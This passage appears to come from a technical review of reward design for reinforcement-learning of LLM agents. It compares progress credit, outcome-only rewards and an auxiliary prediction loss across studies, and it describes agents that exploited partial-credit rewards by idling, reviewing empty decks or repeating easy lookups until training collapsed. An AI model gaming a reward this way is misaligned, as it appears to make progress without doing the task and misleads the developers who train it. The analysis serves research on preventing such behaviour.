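The best-controlled comparison comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. They generated 500 artificial websites, such as shops and banks, and trained a small policy to click and type its way through tasks on them. The reward for a step was

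r = 1 if the task is complete + α × change in progress − γ if the site rejects the action's update − η

The constants α, γ and η are fixed. Progress is the weighted share of conditions on the site's state that have been met, such as having created the right record. The penalty η applies at every step, so waiting or repeatedly returning to the same states always loses reward.

With this reward, the policy completed 58.7% of tasks on new websites, compared with 42.6% without the progress term. Both figures are averages over three runs on the same sites, which makes this stronger evidence than *Tev*'s single runs. But the policy had fewer than 10 million parameters and was trained with PPO, so the result may not carry over to large language models or to GRPO.

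The same experiments show that progress credit cannot replace a workable task. A language model generated the websites, and before any repair only 48.6% of the tasks had a route to completion that the software could find. The full method checked and repaired the sites, which raised that share to 94.8%. When Zhang and colleagues left out the step that checks whether tasks are possible, the share fell to 75.6% and the policy's success rate fell to 38.5%, below the 42.6% it reached on sound websites with no progress reward.

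A step can also be possible but out of the agent's reach. Suppose that an agent passes the first of ten checks in 2% of its attempts, and that no later check can pass before the first. With eight attempts per group, the chance that at least one earns any credit is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

The other 85% of groups provide no signal, however many checks come later, because partial credit helps only if some attempts get further than others. Easier early checks would fix this, and so would easier tasks, which may be why *Tev*'s smaller model trained only on the easiest environments.

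### What separates these runs from the collapses

Two features of the reward and training method account for most of the differences:

| Partial credit | Could the agent earn it without progress? | Did training divide by the group's spread? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's prediction reward | Yes, by staying where nothing changes | Yes | Collapsed |
| Slide agent's bonus for calls | Yes, by reviewing an empty deck | Yes | Collapsed |
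| Voice agent's bonus for calls | Yes, by repeating easy lookups | Yes | Improved |
| Terminal agent's credit per check | Only where the checks were weak | No | Improved |
| Graded files | Not by the 14 methods tested | Unclear | Improved slightly |
| Website progress | No obvious way | No | Improved |

In both collapses, the agent could earn a reward without making progress on the task, and the training method magnified that reward. Most of the successful agents lacked at least one of these conditions. Wang's own tests fit this pattern, because the prediction reward caused no collapse under PPO even though the agent could exploit it just as easily.

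Only the voice agent had both features and still improved, so they evidently make collapse possible but not certain. This may be partly because its bonus rewarded something it needed to learn, whereas Wang's agents could predict well by exploring less. The caller may also matter, since a customer who considers the problem resolved ends the conversation, after which the agent can earn no more reward. No experiment has separated these explanations. A useful one would train the voice agent for several times as long and log how often it repeats successful lookups.

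### Learning from the outcome alone

A developer can avoid the risks of partial credit by rewarding only success, as Pu and colleagues did with their AppWorld agent. Their groups of 32 attempts provided a learning signal early in training without partial credit, because almost every group soon contained a success.

Partial credit also adds little in some cases where the outcome is informative enough. In the mathematics experiments of Gao and colleagues, even carefully corrected step scores improved results by less than one point over a reward for correct answers alone. That gain is small, given that the uncorrected scores ruined the model.

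The outcome-only approach works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. For the voice agent, 16% of groups of four contained both a success and a failure, which would imply a success rate of roughly 4% if every task had the same rate. Groups of 32 would then raise the share of these useful groups to about 75%, but would require eight times as many conversations per task. In reality, success rates differ between tasks, and larger groups would help less on tasks the agent almost never solves.

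Training usually stagnates on those tasks. *Tev*'s 9-billion-parameter model learned nothing measurable from the outcome reward, and the terminal agent gained little from its pass-or-fail reward. Stagnation is less harmful than collapse because it leaves the developer with a working model. But models trained on an outcome reward can still collapse, as Deng and colleagues' search agents did.

### Prediction as a training loss

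Wang also tried to keep the benefits of prediction while removing the reward for it. The model still learned to write out what it would observe next, but through the auxiliary loss, which adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_GRPO + μ · L_pred

L_pred = −(1/N) Σ log π(yₖ | earlier text)

Here y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the correct prediction and μ is the weight of the extra term.

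With a prediction reward, the update also reinforces the actions that led to a predictable observation, so the agent learns to stay where it is. The auxiliary loss changes only the probability the model assigns to a given text, without crediting the actions that preceded it. It also never enters the advantages, so dividing by a group's spread cannot magnify it. However, the loss can still disturb the agent's choices because both objectives change the same parameters.

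With the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 96 of the 140 ALFWorld games (68.6%), compared with 60 (42.9%) for ordinary training on matched seeds. Taken alone, this result would look like strong evidence that learning to predict the environment makes a better agent.

Wang then ran a kind of placebo test, training the agent in some runs to reproduce shuffled predictions, which no longer matched what happened, and in others to reproduce random text. These agents did at least as well as the one trained on correct targets, so knowledge of the environment cannot explain the gain.

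The cause must be either something all these targets have in common or chance. The extra loss may help because it keeps changing the model even when every attempt in a group fails. It could also act as a general restraint on the policy, but not by keeping the output varied, since entropy fell as low as 0.04 in the run with correct targets. Wang's results do not show which explanation is right.

A placebo test would also be useful for progress credit. A developer could shuffle the progress scores among the failed attempts in each group, which keeps the spread of scores but breaks their link to actual progress. If the agent still improved, the benefit would not come from rewarding the attempts that got further. Wang's random reward is the closest existing test, and it halved the agent's success.

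The auxiliary loss was also unreliable in a larger model. At 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs with correct targets and full weight collapsed, and the third recovered after three failed evaluations. The three agents averaged 24.1% over their last six evaluations, compared with 32.8% for ordinary training. Three runs that differ this much cannot establish a typical result, but they show that moving a signal from the reward into the loss is not enough to make it safe.

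### How the options compare

| Option | What it requires | Result | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress graded on files | Known correct intermediate states | Average graded score of 0.29 | 0.25 with the outcome only, one run each |
| Progress graded on websites | Working sites and conditions on their data | 58.7% success | 42.6% without the progress term, three runs each |
| Credit per passed check | Many separate checks and a large critic | 49.4% → 64.0% | A pass-or-fail run with other tasks and another starting model |
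| Bonus per successful call | A tool that reports success or failure | 24% → 53% | The untrained model |
| Outcome only, large groups | Occasional success and many attempts per task | 87.3% on development tasks | Groups of 8, which did 16.4 points worse |
| Auxiliary prediction loss | Text for the model to reproduce | 68.6% on ALFWorld at 4 billion parameters | 42.9% without it, and placebo targets that did as well or better |

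The results in the third column come from different benchmarks, so we can't rank the methods by the size of their results. The last column matters more. Only the website study compared training with and without partial credit over several runs, and it used a tiny policy. The two large agents with the most impressive gains, for terminal work and voice calls, had the weakest controls.

The simplest starting point is an outcome reward with groups as large as the budget allows. It needs no additional scoring, and within a few steps the developer can see how many groups contain a success. If almost none do, the strongest candidate to add is a reward for progress measured on the state of the environment, because repeating an action does not earn it twice. Mean-only normalization then keeps a small progress reward from being scaled up.
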